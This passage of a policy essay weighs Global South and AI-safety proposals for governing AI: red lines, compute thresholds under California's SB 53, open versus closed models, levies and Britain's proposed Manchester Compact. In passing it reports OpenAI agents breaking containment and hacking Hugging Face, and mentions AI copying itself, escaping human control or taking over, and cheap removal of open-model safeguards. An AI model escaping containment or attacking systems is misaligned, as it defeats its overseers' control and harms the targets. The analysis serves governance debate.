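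The precautionary principle suits the safety advocates' concerns better than those of the coalitions that endorsed it. It is meant for dangers that haven't been proven, and nobody can yet prove that AI will escape human control. But researchers have already documented discrimination by automated systems, so governments don't need a rule about uncertainty to act on it. The coalitions' statement doesn't deny that AI could escape human control, and after endorsing precaution they would find it hard to dismiss that danger for lack of proof.

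Decolonial and safety proposals overlap on bans, though they use different vocabulary. The Global South Alliance wants red lines for the development of AI systems as well as their use, according to Derechos Digitales' *Global South Alliance written submission to the UN Global Dialogue* (2026). A red line on development could stop a company from training a model at all, which many safety advocates want. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. Its supporters included leading safety researchers, and its suggested bans covered mass surveillance and social scoring along with AI that copies itself without permission. The Alliance's test is whether a use is compatible with human rights, democracy and the well-being of society, as CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive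 UN AI governance process* reports, and a system that helped someone start a pandemic would fail that test.

Decolonial and safety advocates both complain about corporate power, and California shows why. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how SB 53, the state's 2025 law on catastrophic AI risk, lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, but the state said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his stricter earlier bill.

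But a stronger version of the California law would not help the content moderators in Nairobi. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Trauma that builds up over months of reading about abuse doesn't qualify. The treaty on transnational corporations might help the moderators, because the coalitions want it to cover human rights violations throughout a company's supply chain. Neither safety advocates nor the coalitions have much reason to oppose the other's proposal, so both groups could readily support the treaty and liability for disasters.

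Decolonial and safety proposals are harder to reconcile on outside evaluation. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations and publish figures on how it uses its computing power. The coalitions want democratic accountability, which a company doesn't provide by choosing its own evaluators. The South Centre asked in July for developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. If they did, evaluators might routinely test models in Zulu and Yoruba.

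### Who should have the technology?

Limiting the leading AI companies need not hurt anyone in a poorer country. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts that research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. A school in Accra would keep the AI services it uses now, and the extra capacity might make them cheaper. Companies that are behind the leaders could also catch up.

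Because of the last effect, many safety advocates want to go further. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting. A lasting limit has to apply to followers too, since they would otherwise reach the same danger later. Governments would then need some control over who gets chips and model weights.

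In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States issued an "AI diffusion" rule that let 18 allies buy advanced chips more or less freely. None of them was in Africa or Latin America. About 120 other countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya, faced national caps on anything beyond small orders. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Under such a rule, the chips for a large public computing centre in Nairobi would count against Kenya's cap even if the centre worked only on malaria, while Google would face no cap on its data centres in Ohio.

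Supporters of wider access have a safety argument as well as a fairness argument. If governments restrict chips and open models, today's leaders keep the most powerful technology and face fewer rivals. Such centralisation of power was the second most common worry in the survey of 272 experts on AI risk. A ministry that relies on a closed model also depends on a company that can raise the price, change the model overnight or leave the country. Lean cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American language models received about 93 percent of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6 percent. Those figures exclude copies of open models that people run themselves instead of relying on a company's service.

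Some evidence also suggests that open models have been safer than critics feared. Before OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one to help with biological and cyber attacks. That model still did worse at these tasks than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high danger.

That result is now more than a year old, and open models have improved a lot since. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by only about three months on average. If the gap stays close to that, open models will soon be able to do whatever closed models can. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, as researchers did in 2023 with a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A closed model's developer can cut off access when an agent built on it misbehaves, but nobody can do that for thousands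 of private copies of an open model.

Countries with weak defences would suffer most from a mistake. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in November 2026 that AI tools appeared to have enabled a recent attack on the country's welfare ministry. The British budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, including those of schools and hospitals. Few members of the Group of 77 could afford a similar response, so some of the governments that most want open models are also the most vulnerable to their misuse.

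For the few capabilities that could kill very large numbers of people, the case for containment is stronger than the case for open release, because a release, unlike a delay, can't be undone. The case for containment is much weaker for most of what poorer countries need, such as a Swahili chatbot for a clinic, which doesn't require the ability to design a virus. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tried to separate useful abilities from dangerous ones by leaving texts on dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The missing material was then hard to teach to the model, and there was little loss of other abilities. But the models tested were small, and a user could still paste dangerous information into a prompt. The method is also harder to apply to hacking, since a model that writes good software already has many of the skills involved.

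The two sides use "CERN for AI" for opposite plans. The coalitions want to spread computing power across many centres. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The coalitions might welcome an end to the race between private companies, but the plan would also bar anyone outside the laboratory from developing such systems.

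Decolonial and safety proposals can agree much more easily on public computing for less powerful systems. SB 53, the California safety law, also created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Chips exist for such projects, since the leading laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Price is a bigger obstacle than supply. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites an estimate that the chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as rich ones, relative to income per head. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The proposed $3 billion Global Fund for AI would cover about four weeks of that spending.

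### A rule for large developers only

Suppose a treaty applied only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) operations, and required them to let outsiders test the model, report serious incidents and pay into a fund for poorer countries. Parts of this already exist in American law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that California's choices in applying its law will affect AI governance around the world, including in countries whose citizens can't vote in California.

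The treaty seems to fit common but differentiated responsibilities well. Everyone has a duty not to cause a catastrophe, but only the most powerful developers have to show they are meeting it. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that began as a Chinese government event, similarly recommends in its report, led by experts from Beijing and Cambridge, that obligations depend on a country's level of development, technological capacity and ability to govern AI. It argues that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens without real influence over decisions.

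Sorting developers by size works better than sorting countries by wealth. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets only for a list of developed countries. China wasn't on the list, and within a decade it was the world's largest emitter. A similar list for AI could exempt Alibaba and DeepSeek, because China negotiates alongside the Group of 77. A threshold based on computing operations applies to a company wherever it is based.

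However, a threshold is based on how much computing a developer used, which is a poor guide to what the model can do. The developers in this table are invented.

| Developer | Operations | Model's capability | Does the treaty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratory with ordinary methods | 3 × 10²⁶ | Very high | Yes |
| American laboratory with better methods | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | Very high | No |
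| Chinese company that publishes its weights | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | Very high | No |
| Public research centre in Nairobi | 0.01 × 10²⁶ | Modest | No |

The exemption is meant for the centre in Nairobi, but it also covers two large companies. This became a practical problem on 4 December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Under SB 53, a company with even one model above that threshold still counts as a frontier developer, but it has to publish a report before releasing a model only if that model is above the threshold.

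A day later, in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on checking computing power. Some of these plans would let everyone share better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every computer cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If smaller clusters are enough, inspectors will miss some. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that Fable 5.0 needed about 3 × 10²⁶ and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, anyone with those methods could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10²⁶ operations. These numbers are guesses, but if efficiency keeps improving, models trained below any fixed threshold will eventually be as capable as those it was meant to catch.

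Regulators could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. This would make up for about two years of progress if methods became three times as efficient each year, but it would also reach much smaller developers. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training and rents for about $2 an hour. At those rates, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, and a run of 10²⁵ costs about $14 million. CERN spends more than $1 billion a year, so a "CERN for AI" with a similar budget could afford either run.

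Cheaper training helps the coalitions because a public centre could build a much better model than its budget once allowed, but it worries safety advocates because a group that nobody is watching could do the same. Still, the final training run is only part of the cost of a model. The experiments that lead up to it also need a lot of computing power, which Kaplan still calls perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

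The comparison with climate law also has a limit. Emissions add up, so exempting a small emitter from a treaty does little harm to the climate, but a single exempt developer could do enormous harm by releasing one dangerous model. The World Internet Conference's report itself warns that a gap in one country's rules could become a risk to the whole world, which is a good reason to hold every country to the most basic duties.

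A better treaty would separate the duty to test from the duty to pay. Any developer whose model might have a dangerous capability would have to test for it, in Nairobi as well as San Francisco, and the richest companies would cover the cost for those that can't afford it. A 1 percent levy on computing and infrastructure spending would raise about $400 million a year from Anthropic alone, at its late-2026 rate of spending. The levy could also pay for public testing institutes in developing countries. Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, which excused developing countries from targets, this treaty would give them the same duty as everyone else and help them meet it.

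Someone would still have to decide which models to test. Counting the operations used in training is an easy first filter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass common limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better methods, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Each company would also be policing itself, which the coalitions are unlikely to accept as an end to corporate impunity.

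### Pauses and the Manchester Compact

Pakistan and Nigeria had already objected to calls for slower AI development in September 2026. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping applies to some proposals much more than others. A cap on research at OpenAI and Anthropic would make it easier for Pakistan's engineers to catch up, while a cap on Pakistan's chip purchases would be gatekeeping.

Two months later Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four guardrails:

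- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Developing countries' governments have had little time to respond to the Compact, which was announced on 30 November. It offers the Southern coalitions something, since openness and independent checks would make companies more accountable, and Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI's future. But its guardrails don't mention money, technology transfer or data workers. The Global South Alliance had put financing and labour protection near the top of its list in *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The closest provision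 in the British plan is an offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries.

The guardrail of keeping AI away from "bad actors" could also revive the dispute over open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who uses them, so a strict reading of the guardrail would rule out the open-source AI that the South Centre recommends.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, says that Burnham has to overcome American reservations, China's ambitions and pressure from technology companies. He may also have trouble with countries outside the G20. Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union are members, but most of the Group of 77 have no seat of their own. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Kenya,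 for example, would then comment through the African Union on a text that British officials had drafted.
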